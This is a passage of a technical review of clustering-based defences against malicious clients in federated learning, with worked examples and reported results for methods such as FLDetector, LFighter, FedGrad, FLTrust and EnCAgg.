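FLGuardian withstood all three attacks on both datasets at 10% and none of them at 60%. As the ten-client example predicted, the two methods that keep the larger group did worse than plain averaging at 60% under the two subtler attacks on MNIST, scoring 11 to 16 points below its 88 to 89%. Averaging still includes the honest clients' updates, which the size rule discards when it keeps the malicious group. On CIFAR-10, all three methods failed so badly that the differences between them mean little.

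At most 60% of the updates in a round were malicious, because each malicious client decided in each round whether to attack. If each of the 12 had attacked in half of the rounds, 11 or more, enough for a majority, would have attacked together in only about one round in 300. Either they attacked far more often, or the methods also failed in rounds when most of the updates were honest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show where the decline began, because it has no results between 10% and 60%.

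Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FedLAD*, tested a wider range of malicious shares, from 20% to 80%, with clients that flipped labels to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They compared their method with five others, including Sherpa, which finds malicious clients with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. They class Sherpa as a clustering defence and put the highest malicious share that such defences can tolerate at 50%, so replacing k-means with another clustering algorithm doesn't by itself remove the limit.

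FedLAD reportedly kept the attack's success rate low up to a malicious share of 80%. It keeps only updates that are linearly independent, meaning that the server can't reproduce any of them by scaling and adding the others. This would catch clients that send exact copies of one another's updates. But updates that have millions of entries and come from different data are almost always linearly independent, whether the clients are honest or not, so it is unclear how the test would single out clients that flip labels.

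Xiong and colleagues also claim high model accuracy only for malicious shares between 20% and 50%. Above 50%, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the defense works, because a model that has learned very little will rarely give the attacker's chosen answer.

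## How can the split fail while most clients are honest?

An honest majority makes it possible for the honest clients to form the larger group but doesn't guarantee it, because k-means splits updates by distance alone. Even if every client is honest, k-means still produces two groups, and the server discards one. If honest clients have very different data, or one malicious update is extreme, the widest gap may not lie between honest and malicious clients. If malicious updates closely resemble honest ones, there may be no gap between them.

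### When every client is honest

A server that discards the smaller of two k-means groups in every round excludes honest clients whenever there is no attack. Lesaignoux and colleagues point out that the server can exclude up to half of them this way.

Discarding honest updates reduces accuracy only slightly when clients have similar data. Li and colleagues ran the cosine split on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients and federated averaging. With IID data, it was about as accurate as plain averaging because the remaining updates contained much the same information as the discarded ones. With non-IID data, its accuracy was 61.45%, compared with 63.35% for plain averaging. A small drop in overall accuracy can also hide a larger drop on a class that only a few clients have.

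The server can avoid needless exclusions by splitting the clients only when two groups fit their updates much better than one. Auror requires a minimum distance between the centres of the two groups. A fixed minimum may suit only part of the training run, because honest updates and the distances between them usually shrink as the model converges.

If *FedSV* adds a fixed penalty for a second group, the penalty has the same weakness, since halving every value cuts J to a quarter. The paper also gives a relative form, in which the server splits the clients only if this lowers J by at least a fraction λ. In the example with seven honest clients near 1 and three malicious ones near −1, the split lowers J by 99%. Splitting the seven honest clients alone lowers J by 63%, about the same as the best split of any bell curve (64%). λ therefore has to be well above 0.64, or the server will split clients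 that differ only by chance. In the experiments, λ was 0, so the server always accepted two groups, and at least four of the 20 clients were malicious. The experiments therefore didn't test whether the penalty protects honest clients when there is no attack.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, use the gap statistic, which compares the clients' values with random numbers that have no groups. Their server first gives each client a suspicion score, based on how far its last ten updates were from the server's predictions. It then tests the n scores:

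1. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. For each number of groups k from 1 to 10, run k-means and record Vₖ, the sum of squared distances from the scores to their group means.
3. Draw n random numbers evenly from between 0 and 1, cluster them in the same way and record their sum, Rₖ. Do this 20 times.
4. Calculate Gap(k) = (average of log Rₖ) − log Vₖ.
5. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s, where s is a margin for random variation among the 20 sets.

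If the chosen k is 1, the server keeps every client. If k is higher, the server splits the clients into two groups with k-means and removes the group with the higher average score, whatever its size.

Rearranging step 5 shows what it takes for the server to split the clients at all:

log(V₁ / V₂) > (average of log(R₁ / R₂)) + s

Cutting an evenly spread set of numbers in half leaves each half with a quarter of the variance, so R₁ / R₂ is typically around 4. If the server applied the test to the ten updates in the example above, V₁ / V₂ would be 71 and the server would split them. For the seven honest updates alone, the ratio is 2.7, so the server would keep them all.

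Because step 1 rescales the scores, the test does not account for how large the differences between them are. If five honest clients have scores very close to 0.100 and three have scores very close to 0.101, the rescaled scores are near 0 and 1, and the server splits the clients over a trivial difference. The server also repeats the test in every round until it finds a split, which makes a false alarm more likely. In the MNIST tests, it began checking at round 50 of 1,000, leaving room for 95 separate ten-round windows. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% in each window, the chance of at least one during the run would be 62%. After a false alarm, the server permanently removes the clients it flagged and starts training again.

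On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, Zhang and colleagues used 300 clients, 84 of them malicious. FLDetector caught every malicious client under all four attacks. With plain averaging, it also flagged between 0% and 20% of the honest clients, or at most about 43 of 216. With Krum, the trimmed mean or the median as the aggregation rule, it flagged at most 3%. A robust rule keeps the shared model more stable under attack, which probably makes the server's predictions more accurate. All these runs included attackers, so they measure how well the server separates malicious clients from honest ones when both are present.

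Lesaignoux and colleagues propose a test for the clients' cosine similarities to the mean update. The server sorts the similarities, cuts the list at the largest gap and accepts two groups if three conditions hold:

- The largest gap is at least a set multiple of the average gap.
- The distance between the two group means is at least a set multiple of the larger group's standard deviation, where "larger" refers to the deviation and not to the number of clients.
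- The distance between the means is at least 0.02, which is 1% of the range from −1 to 1.

The last condition prevents splits over trivial differences, but its practical value is unknown because the accuracy experiments used a fixed similarity threshold instead. A fixed threshold can also avoid splitting an honest group, if every client's similarity is above it. The paper also offers the option of using the average similarity as the threshold, which always excludes at least one client unless all the similarities are equal.

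None of these tests can show whether a group is malicious. In the kangaroo example, the honest clients form two tight groups that are far apart, so a server using a minimum distance, a modest penalty or the gap statistic would still split them.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Unusual honest clients can also shift the boundary so that it no longer separates the malicious clients from the honest ones. Suppose three honest clients send 0, three other honest clients send 4, and four malicious clients send 5. K-means groups the 4s and 5s together because that gives a J of 1.7, while separating the malicious clients from everyone else would give 24.

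The server keeps the seven clients that sent 4 or 5. Their average is 4.57, while the honest average is 2. Averaging all ten clients gives 3.2, which is closer to the honest average. The malicious share is 40% among all ten clients but 57% among the seven kept, because the three discarded clients were all honest.

Allowing three groups makes this worse. The six honest clients then form two groups of three, while the four malicious clients form the largest group, so the result is 5. Honest clients can be a majority overall without forming the largest group if differences in their data split them into smaller groups.

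Better clustering could not reliably fix this, because the honest clients differ so much, with a variance of 4. By the lower bound given earlier, when four of ten clients may be malicious, no rule based only on the updates can guarantee a squared error below twice the honest variance, which is 8 here. The squared error of k-means in the example is 6.6. The median of the ten values is 4, also far from 2.

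Li and colleagues measured the effect on ClippedClustering. They divided CIFAR-10 so unevenly that each client had no examples of some classes. The setup otherwise matched their IID tests with federated averaging. When the malicious clients reversed their gradient at each training step (sign flipping), accuracy was 78.01% with IID data and 24.31% with non-IID data.

Part of that difference comes from the uneven data, which lowered ClippedClustering's accuracy by 17 percentage points even without any malicious clients. Sign flipping lowered it by another 38 points, compared with less than 2 when the data were IID.

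The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for the non-IID tests.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Coordinate-wise median | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.35 | 57.62 | 62.52 |
| Reversed honest average, at half length | 56.89 | 20.60 | 53.31 |
| Reversed honest average, at 100 times its length | 10.00 | 16.96 | 31.24 |
| Sign flipping | 10.00 | 48.60 | 24.31 |
| Label flipping | 51.60 | 45.22 | 50.77 |
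| Values within the honest clients' normal spread | 58.89 | 49.49 | 56.51 |
| Random noise | 10.00 | 42.58 | 48.55 |

ClippedClustering still helped against the three attacks that reduced plain averaging to chance accuracy. Against the other three, and with no attack, it did slightly worse than averaging. The median was twice as accurate as ClippedClustering under sign flipping but far less accurate when attackers sent the reversed average at half length, so replacing clustering with a robust centre does not help in general. Li and colleagues also found that the directions of honest updates were less alike when the data were non-IID, which makes it harder for a cosine-based split to keep the honest clients together.

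Excluding unusual clients can remove whole classes from training. *FedSV* gives an example with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates. Each of the 20 clients had examples of only three digits, and the server assumed that half of the clients were malicious. When only four were, they happened to hold half of the examples of 0, 1 and 2. Honest clients held the other half, but their updates were far from everyone else's, so the server never selected them and the model had no honest examples of those digits. Accuracy was lower than with eight malicious clients.

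Label flipping is especially hard to isolate when each client has only one class. A malicious client might have only pictures of cats and label them all "dog". Its examples all train the model to raise the probability of "dog" and lower the others, as do those of an honest client with only dogs. The malicious update is therefore close to the updates of honest dog clients and far from those of honest cat clients. A two-group split would probably put the attackers and the dog clients in the same group.

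Jebreel and colleagues say that when data are non-IID, clustering defences designed for IID data, including Auror, often exclude honest clients and keep malicious ones. LFighter makes fewer of these mistakes, but an honest majority overall is not enough for it to work. If each client has data from only one class, there must be fewer attackers than clients with the target class. If clients' data are more mixed, at most half of the clients that have the class under attack can be malicious. For example, if only 20 of 100 clients have pictures of cats and 11 of those 20 flip cat labels, the attackers exceed this limit even though 89% of all clients are honest.

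### One extreme update

A single malicious client can shield other malicious clients by sending an update so far from the rest that k-means gives it a group of its own. Suppose seven honest clients send 1, two malicious clients send −1 and another malicious client sends −50. J is 6.2 if −50 is alone in its group, but about 1,601 if all three malicious clients are together, because −50 is far from −1.

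The server therefore discards −50 and keeps the other nine updates, which average 0.56. This is much better than the plain average of −4.5, but the parameter still moves only a little more than half as far as it should. Any third value below about −4.1 would produce the same split.

Clipping fixes this example. The median length of the ten updates is 1, so the server shortens −50 to −1. The three malicious updates are then identical, so k-means puts them together, and the larger group averages 1. Li and colleagues tested clipping against reversed updates at 100 times the normal length. It protected the model well with IID data but much less with non-IID data.

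An update can also stand out by its direction, which clipping doesn't change. Suppose seven honest updates point at 0°, two malicious ones at 80° and a third malicious one at 180°, all with the same length. Average linkage, which ClippedClustering uses, first joins identical updates. The pair at 80° is then a cosine distance of 0.83 from the honest group and 1.17 from the update at 180°, so it joins the honest group. The server discards only the update at 180°. K-means would put all three malicious updates together, because it tends to form groups of more similar size.

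As another safeguard, the server can apply a robust aggregation rule to the remaining clients' updates. In the example with −50, the median of the nine remaining values is 1, so the two malicious clients that the split missed have no effect. FLDetector relies on combining detection with such a rule. Its server stops looking for malicious clients after the first time it removes any, and Zhang and colleagues expect a rule such as the median to withstand the few that remain. However, the median may also ignore honest clients with rare data.

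The server could instead repeat the split, first removing the client that sent −50 and then the two that sent −1. It would need a reliable test for when to stop, because k-means would otherwise keep splitting the honest clients.

An outlier can interfere with such a test too. Suppose seven clients have a similarity of 0.95 to the mean update and two have 0.40. The largest gap is 0.55, which is eight times the average gap. If a tenth client has a similarity of −0.10, the largest gap is still 0.55, but the average gap rises, so the largest is only 4.7 times the average. A server that required a ratio of 5 would keep everyone, including the outlier.

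Lesaignoux and colleagues recognise this problem and add a fallback. If any of their three conditions fails, the server still accepts two groups when the ratio passes a stricter limit and the group means are at least 0.05 apart. But a ratio that fails the original limit also fails the stricter one, so the fallback can't help in this example. It can help only when the outlier makes its own group so spread out that the second condition fails.

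### Malicious updates close to honest ones

Attackers can also send updates close enough to the honest ones to fall in the larger group. The server then chooses the right group but still averages in malicious updates. Some of the attackers who mislabelled only part of their data escaped Auror in this way.

The damage in one round may be small. For example, if three malicious updates of 0.5 join 17 honest ones that average 1, the overall average is 0.925. But the damage can build up over many rounds, because the malicious clients can push in the same harmful direction each time, while the honest clients' random differences tend to cancel out.

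The attack that Li and colleagues tailored to ClippedClustering works this way. With single gradients and IID data, the method withstood a malicious share of 15% but faltered above 25%. With non-IID data, training diverged at 15%, when 17 of the 20 clients were honest. By the earlier calculation, the server would have had to misplace seven of those 17 to make the two groups equal in size. That margin for sorting errors does not protect against this attack, because the malicious clients are in the larger group.

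ClippedClustering did better when clients trained for 50 steps before sending an update. With IID data, the MNIST model converged at every tested share of malicious clients. With non-IID data, models still tended not to converge when more than 15% of clients were malicious.

A server that monitors only accuracy may detect this kind of damage late or miss it. In one non-IID test on MNIST with single gradients and a 15% malicious share, the model still classified 92% of the digits correctly after 4,000 rounds, although its error had reached at least 100,000. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so the attackers had badly distorted the probabilities without often changing which was highest.

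One remedy is to make honest updates less noisy so that malicious ones stand out more. Li and colleagues tried this on IID CIFAR-10 data against the attack that stays within the honest clients' normal spread. ClippedClustering had failed against this attack when clients sent single gradients from batches of 64 images, but it improved as the batches grew. With 2,500 images per batch, it was the only rule they tested that reached acceptable accuracy. At that size, each client uses its whole dataset for every gradient, about 39 times as many images as a batch of 64. Larger batches also remove only the noise from sampling each client's data, not the real differences between clients with non-IID data.

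The server can also check whether each client's updates are consistent over time. Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector, which does this, on CIFAR-10 with 28 malicious clients among 100. The malicious clients planted a backdoor while keeping their updates within a range that robust rules tend to accept. With median aggregation alone, the backdoor worked on 95.2% of test images. When FLDetector removed suspects first, this fell to 1.8%, and accuracy on ordinary images was 64.3%, compared with 65.8% without an attack. FLDetector missed two malicious clients, but median aggregation withstood their updates. This is strong evidence that a client's history can expose attacks that are hard to detect in a single round.

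But its detection under this attack began to worsen above 20 malicious clients, and under another attack above 30. Detection also worsened when the clients' data differed too much. The scores depend on recent behaviour, so when the malicious clients alternated between 50 rounds of attacking and 50 rounds of behaving normally, their average score fell to about the honest level during each pause. In that test, the server caught them around round 60, soon after the first attack began.

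### Beyond trusted and untrusted clients

Some recent defences try to correct the initial split. In *FedDLAD* (2025), Ding, Yang and Huang criticised defences that divide clients into a trusted and an untrusted group and then average only the trusted one. This gives full influence to any malicious client placed in the trusted group and excludes any honest client placed in the untrusted group.

Their method sorts clients by how weakly each one's model is connected to its nearest neighbours, and then makes two corrections. The first applies to both groups. For each parameter, the server finds the quartiles of all the clients' values, which mark off the middle half, and sets a normal range around them. It reverses the sign of any value outside that range. The second correction, called "pardon", restores some untrusted clients:

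1. Average the corrected updates of the trusted clients to make a reference update.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the reference and each corrected update in the untrusted group.
3. Select a set number of the most similar updates, leaving out any with a similarity of zero or less.
4. Average the selected updates, giving more weight to those with higher similarity, and combine the result with the reference.

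Ding and colleagues tested each part against backdoors, using 50 clients, ten of them malicious. The server picked 25 clients per round, so honest clients always outnumbered malicious ones by at least 15 to 10. The table gives results for non-IID data as percentages. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Measure | First sorting only | With sign reversal | With sign reversal and pardon |
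|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Attack success | 96.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 87.0 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| SVHN | Attack success | 85.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | Accuracy | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 50.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 73.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

The first sorting alone kept attack success at or below 0.5% on all three datasets with IID data, but it did not stop the backdoor with non-IID data, despite the guaranteed honest majority. Reversing outlying values provided most of the protection, and the pardon step raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. These results support the criticism, although the first sorting looked for outliers and did not use k-means.

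Both corrections can still fail honest clients. If nine honest clients send 0 for a parameter and one sends 5, both quartiles are 0, so the normal range contains only 0. The server changes the 5 to −5, and the average becomes −0.5 instead of 0.5. Excluding the client would give an average of 0 for that parameter, which is closer to the correct value. The pardon step favours clients that resemble the trusted group, so honest clients with the most unusual data are the least likely to return. If most of the trusted group is malicious, the server will use the wrong reference and may pardon more attackers.

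*A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes FLAC, which sorts the clients twice. The server first links all the clients in a network with the smallest possible total distance, then cuts the longest link to form two groups. It flags the more tightly packed group, on the theory that attackers send similar updates because they share an aim. It then clusters the clients again with DBSCAN. If they all fall into one group, it concludes that there are no attackers. Otherwise, it flags the clients that vary the most. The server removes every client flagged in either step and clips the remaining updates.

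The first step flags one of its two groups every time, so the check for a single group must override it in rounds without an attack. The first step could also single out honest clients whose data are alike. The server ignores the clustering if it flags more than half of the clients, because Yuan and colleagues consider a malicious majority unrealistic. FLAC doesn't automatically trust the larger group, but it still assumes that most clients are honest.

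## Can the server choose the right group without relying on its size?

The size rule keeps the wrong group whenever malicious clients form the larger one, so several defences use other rules to choose between the groups. No method that uses only the updates can always succeed, as the two-worlds argument shows. Such a method can still work against attackers that imitate honest clients badly, although other steps in its calculation often rely on an honest majority. The server can also use outside information or avoid choosing a single group.

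### Keeping the more varied group

Clients that flip the same labels share an aim, so their updates tend to be more alike than those of honest clients. LFighter uses this tendency. After splitting the clients by their gradients for two output neurons, the server scores each group:

1. For each client, find the largest angle between its gradient and any other gradient in the group.
2. Average these angles over the group.
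3. Multiply the average by the group's share of all clients.

The server discards the group with the lower score. If the groups are about equally varied, it discards the smaller one. If they are about the same size, it discards the less varied one.

Suppose six of ten clients are malicious and have an average largest angle of 20 degrees, while the four honest clients have an average of 60 degrees. The malicious group scores 0.6 × 20 = 12 and the honest group scores 0.4 × 60 = 24, so the server correctly discards the malicious majority. If the malicious average is 50 degrees instead, the malicious group scores 0.6 × 50 = 30 and the server discards the honest clients.

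If 60% of clients are malicious, the server discards their group only if it is less than two-thirds as spread out as the honest group. At 80%, the threshold falls to a quarter. Attackers control how spread out their own updates are, and a single attacker may be enough to change the outcome. If five attackers stay within 20 degrees of each other and a sixth is 50 degrees from each of them, every attacker's largest angle to another attacker is 50 degrees. The group then scores 30, provided k-means still puts the sixth attacker with the others.

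The score can also fail when the size rule would succeed. Seven honest clients with similar data might have an average largest angle of 10 degrees and score 7, while three more varied attackers average 30 degrees and score 9. The server would then discard the honest majority. A group of one always scores 0 because it contains no second gradient to compare, so if an attacker's extreme update puts it in its own group, the server still keeps the other attackers along with the honest clients.

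Jebreel and colleagues tested attacker ratios only up to 50%, consistent with the limits they set on the number of attackers. Their score therefore refines the size rule for settings with an honest majority, though it sometimes works without one.

If each client has only one class, LFighter compares group sizes directly. Attackers that relabel 7s as 1s and honest clients with 1s both have their largest gradients at the output neuron for 1. The server looks for two groups whose largest gradients are at the same neuron and discards the smaller group, so this version works only if there are fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class.

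### Checking clients against their own past

FLDetector relies on a client's updates being consistent from one round to the next. When the shared model changes, an honest client's gradient changes by an amount that depends on the curvature of its error function. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. The server predicts client i's gradient in round t from its previous one:

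ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t − 1) + H(t) × (w(t) − w(t − 1))

Here w is the shared model and H is an estimated Hessian. The server measures each client's prediction error, ‖ĝᵢ(t) − gᵢ(t)‖, and divides it by the sum of all the clients' errors in that round. It averages the client's last ten results to get a suspicion score. As described earlier, the server removes the higher-scoring group if the gap statistic indicates a split.

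The prediction would be exact if the server used each client's own Hessian, averaged along the path between the two models, and the client computed its gradient on its whole dataset. The server does not have access to the clients' error functions, so it uses one Hessian for all of them. It estimates that Hessian from how the aggregated update changed as the model changed over the last ten rounds.

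Suppose the model has one parameter, w, and every honest client's gradient is w − 10. The Hessian is 1, so when w moves from 0 to 2, the server expects each client's gradient to rise by 2. An honest client's gradient goes from −10 to −8, as expected. An attacker that reverses its gradient sends 10 and then 8, but the server expected 12. The prediction error is 4 for the attacker and 0 for the honest client.

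Without the Hessian, the server would expect each client to repeat its previous gradient, and both errors would be 2. Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector without this term on FEMNIST. Under an attack that aimed to lower overall accuracy, with the median as the aggregation rule, it classified 67% of clients correctly, while the full method classified 100% correctly. Under the scaling attack with plain averaging, accuracy was 7% without the term and 85% with it.

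The full method also protected the shared model well when 28% of clients were malicious. Under the attack on overall accuracy, median aggregation alone gave an accuracy of 14.3% on FEMNIST and 27.8% on CIFAR-10. Removing the suspects first raised accuracy to 63.2% and 65.9%, close to the levels without an attack.

However, the server estimates the Hessian from aggregated updates, which include those from malicious clients. In the one-parameter example, if a share s of the clients reverse their gradients and the server averages all the gradients, the result is (1 − 2s)(w − 10), which gives a Hessian of 1 − 2s instead of 1. When the model moves by 2, an honest client's error is then 4s and a malicious client's is 4(1 − s). With 30% of clients malicious, these errors are 1.2 and 2.8, so the server can identify the attackers. With 60% malicious, they are 2.4 and 1.6, so the server removes the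 honest clients.

FLDetector can therefore remove a group of any size, but it still depends on an honest majority because its estimate of the Hessian does. A robust aggregation rule helps. In this example, the median keeps the estimate at exactly 1 as long as most clients are honest, but once more than half are malicious, the attackers' values determine the median.

Consistency also doesn't show that a client's labels are correct. A client that trains normally on flipped labels might have the gradient w + 10, so it would send 10 and then 12, exactly as the server predicts. In a real network its Hessian would probably differ somewhat from the estimate, but so would the Hessian of an honest client with unusual data. None of the four attacks in the FLDetector tests was plain label flipping.

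Attackers could even try to be more predictable than honest clients. Each client receives the shared model every round, so an attacker that knows the learning rate can calculate the aggregated updates, estimate the same Hessian and send exactly the update the server predicts. Honest clients that train on random batches can't match the prediction this closely. If the gap statistic then indicated two groups, the server would remove the honest one, even if there were only a few attackers.

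Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on attackers that balanced their own aim against staying close to the prediction, and found it effective. The attackers always gave their own aim at least a fifth of the weight, so the tests don't cover attackers that match the prediction completely.

The server must also recognise returning clients, and it may remove honest ones. When Dou and colleagues ran FLDetector on CIFAR-10 without an attack, it wrongly flagged 35% of clients. When 30% of clients were malicious and used a mixture of two backdoor attacks, it classified 69% of clients correctly, slightly below the 70% that a server would achieve by calling every client honest.

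### Keeping the group closer to the shared model

The malware detection system by Kamiguchi and Nishio keeps the group whose models are closer to the shared model. During a warm-up period, the server averages all the clients' updates, so the shared model moves in the direction of most clients' updates. Models trained on contaminated data should then be further from the shared model.

To see how this depends on the majority, suppose the best value of a parameter is 10 for honest clients and −10 for contaminated ones, and each client pulls the parameter toward its own best value in proportion to its distance from it. If a share s of the clients are contaminated, averaging settles at 10 − 20s. With 20% contaminated, the parameter is at 6, which is 4 from the honest clients' best value and 16 from the contaminated clients'. With 60% contaminated, it is at −2, which is 12 from the honest clients'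 best value and 8 from the contaminated clients', so the server would keep the contaminated group.

Kamiguchi and Nishio varied the share of compromised clients from 20% to 80% on one network traffic dataset. They describe the method as particularly robust when the share is below 50%, as the example would suggest. The server doesn't count each group's members, but it measures distance from a point that the majority has already determined.

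This rule would be unsafe against deliberate attackers, because a client can make its distance as small as it likes. If eight honest clients send updates of length 1.0 and two malicious clients send harmful ones of length 0.5, the server keeps only the two malicious updates. The clients in Kamiguchi and Nishio's setting have no reason to shrink their updates, because the contamination isn't deliberate.

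### Looking for the client with the closest neighbours

*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a backdoor defence, chooses a group by finding one client that is probably honest. The server first splits the clients with k-means, using the similarities between their last-layer gradients. It then adds up the distances from each client's model to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the estimated number of malicious clients. The server treats the client with the lowest total, or "closeness score", as honest and keeps that client's group.

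This applies Krum's way of choosing an update to the choice of a group. The idea is that a small malicious group can't provide enough close neighbours for its members. Nguyen and colleagues write that n − f − 2 is roughly the number of honest clients, which they expect to exceed the number of malicious ones.

Suppose there are ten clients and f is 2, so the server adds up the distances from each client to its six nearest neighbours. Four attackers send identical models at distance 10 from every honest model, and the honest models are 3 apart. Each attacker's nearest neighbours are the three other attackers and three honest clients, so its score is 30. Each honest client's nearest neighbours are the five other honest clients and one attacker, so its score is 25. The honest clients have the lower score, so the server correctly keeps their group.

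If the honest models are 5 apart, their scores rise to 35, and the server keeps the attackers even though six of the ten clients are honest. With seven attackers, each has six identical neighbours and a score of 0, so the server keeps them however alike the honest clients are. Correcting f doesn't necessarily help. In the original example, if f is raised from 2 to the true number of attackers, 4, each score counts only four neighbours. The attackers then score 10 and the honest clients 12, so the server keeps the attackers.

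In addition to this split, FedGrad uses a separate filter that compares each client's last layer with the average across all clients, because the attackers' models may be so alike that they lie close to the average. The filter's cut-off is never above the median score, so it flags about half of the clients or more in every round. To reduce false alarms, the server clears clients that the filters have rarely flagged, by default in fewer than a third of their rounds. This could also clear an attacker that behaves well most of the time.

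Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with 25% of clients malicious. The attackers planted a backdoor using unusual images that honest clients were unlikely to have. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the average only | 95 | 36 | 48.17 |
| Two-group split only | 68 | 35 | 76.04 |
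| Both filters | 100 | 43 | 2.99 |
| Both filters, clearing clients with a good record | 100 | 30 | 2.54 |

The two-group split alone was ineffective, even with a clear honest majority. Combining the filters stopped the backdoor almost completely, but the full method excluded 30% of the honest clients. Accuracy on ordinary images was 82.13%, so excluding them did little visible harm in this test.

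### Using trusted data

Outside information can break the symmetry between honest and malicious groups. FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao and three colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the server a small clean dataset. In each round, the server trains the current model on this data to produce a reference update, u₀, and gives each client a trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity between uᵢ and u₀)

The server rescales every client's update to the length of its reference update, u₀, and averages them, weighting each by its trust score. Suppose six malicious clients send −1, four honest clients send 1 and the reference is positive. The malicious clients get a weight of zero regardless of their number, so the average has the right sign.

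An attacker can still receive some weight by sending an update that points only partly away from the reference. Suppose the reference and four honest updates point at 0 degrees and six malicious updates point at 45 degrees, all with the same length. Each malicious client gets a trust score of 0.71, and the weighted average points at 23 degrees. The model still makes progress, but the attackers can push it sideways in every round.

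Zhang and colleagues included FLTrust in their EnCAgg tests with up to 60% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, it kept accuracy at 79.44% under the news recommendation attack, where the methods that keep the larger group had collapsed. Its accuracy was 20.19% under the small-shift attack and 18.95% under the limited-distance attack, and had already fallen to 56.48% and 53.44% when 10% of clients were malicious. Trusted data therefore helped when malicious updates pointed clearly in the wrong direction, but not when they stayed close to honest ones.

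*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) uses trusted data to choose between two groups:

1. The server measures the loss of each client's model on the trusted data.
2. It splits the losses with k-means, starting from the lowest and the highest loss.
3. It averages the models in the low-loss group, whatever its size.

This requires an honest server and only one honest client. The argument is simple if the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. That model's loss on this data is no higher than that of any honest client's model. If the loss on the trusted data never differs from the true loss by more than δ, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the average true loss of the honest clients' models. The bound does not depend on the number of malicious clients.

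The tests used ten clients with IID data, five of them malicious. The attack began in round 15 of 50. This table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, from round 15 on for tests in which the malicious clients reversed the order of their labels.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Coordinate-wise median | Multi-Krum | Loss-based clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.78 | 33.22 | 65.06 | 64.90 |
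| Fashion-MNIST | 38.16 | 35.77 | 43.11 | 88.67 |
| MNIST | 36.71 | 41.25 | 49.82 | 98.41 |

Loss-based clustering stayed within about 2 points of its attack-free accuracy on all three datasets. Multi-Krum did equally well on CIFAR-10 without any trusted data, but it failed on the other two. On MNIST its accuracy swung sharply from round to round, as one would expect if it selected the honest clients in some rounds and the attackers in others.

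The server measured losses on a trusted dataset of 5,000 images, which was half of the CIFAR-10 test set and as many images as each client had for training. A server with that much data could train a useful model by itself, but the tests don't compare the method with such a model. They also don't show how well the method works with a few dozen trusted examples.

One extreme model can also keep the server from excluding other malicious ones, as in the earlier example with −50. If five honest models each have a loss of 0.3 and five malicious ones have losses of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 100, the server discards only the one with a loss of 100. The argument for keeping only the best model doesn't apply to the average of the other nine, which includes four malicious models.

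The server may also exclude honest clients with unusual data. For example, a client with only pictures of kangaroos may train a model that does badly on the server's more general data. A low loss also doesn't rule out a backdoor, which can leave ordinary predictions intact. The tests covered only label flipping, sign flipping and random noise, all of which damage ordinary predictions.

Researchers also disagree about whether a server should have such data. *MUDGUARD* argues that holding it conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. This objection is strong if the server has to collect examples from its clients, but weaker if an organisation already owns suitable data or if one trusted participant acts as the server.

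### Starting from clients known to be honest

EnCAgg needs at least two clients that the server knows to be honest, but it doesn't need trusted data on the server. After projecting the updates onto two dimensions, the server measures the distance between every two known honest clients. It sorts these distances and, in the standard setting, picks the one a fifth of the way up the list. The server uses that distance as the radius for DBSCAN, and the two clients that far apart as the reference pair.

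If DBSCAN puts the pair in a group, the server treats that group as honest. If DBSCAN labels the pair as noise, the server chooses the group whose centre is closest to the pair on average. The server then drops any member of the chosen group that is more than three radii from every known honest client. None of these steps uses the sizes of the groups.

With up to 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg achieved 80.39% to 81.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the three attacks. All three had defeated DPFLA and FLGuardian at 60%. On a news recommendation dataset, one measure of ranking quality fell only from 65.25 to 62.34 as the malicious share rose from 5% to 80%. These strong results cover the subtle attacks that defeated FLTrust on CIFAR-10.

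Attackers can exploit the projection because two updates that look alike in two dimensions can differ in millions of others. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers that kept their updates near the honest group in the projection while changing them at right angles to it. With up to 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg was 94.67% accurate, compared with 73.11% for plain averaging and 76.08% for FLTrust. EnCAgg's accuracy was about 3 points lower than with 10% of clients malicious, so the attack had only a limited effect.

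This method requires someone to vouch for the known clients and keep them secure. A group of hospitals might be able to do this, but a phone system without client identifiers could not. If attackers take over the reference pair, the server may trust the wrong group.

A simpler option is to average the known clients' updates and ignore everyone else's. This works with any number of malicious clients, but it wastes the other honest clients' data. The EnCAgg tests don't include this option among their seven comparison methods, so they don't show how much accuracy the clustering adds over using the known clients alone.

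### Making test data from the training history

SafeFL's server tests the clients' models on artificial examples, which are meant to provide the advantages of trusted data. It makes the examples from the shared models that it recorded in the early rounds. It repeatedly picks one of these models at random, trains it on the examples for 15 steps, and adjusts the examples to bring the result closer to the model recorded 15 rounds later. After 5,000 adjustments, training on the examples should imitate the clients' joint training.

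However, the artificial examples contain no outside information, because the server made them from the clients' own updates. The server keeps the largest group in the early rounds, so attackers who form that group can determine what these examples contain. Honest models may then have higher losses on them than the attackers' models.

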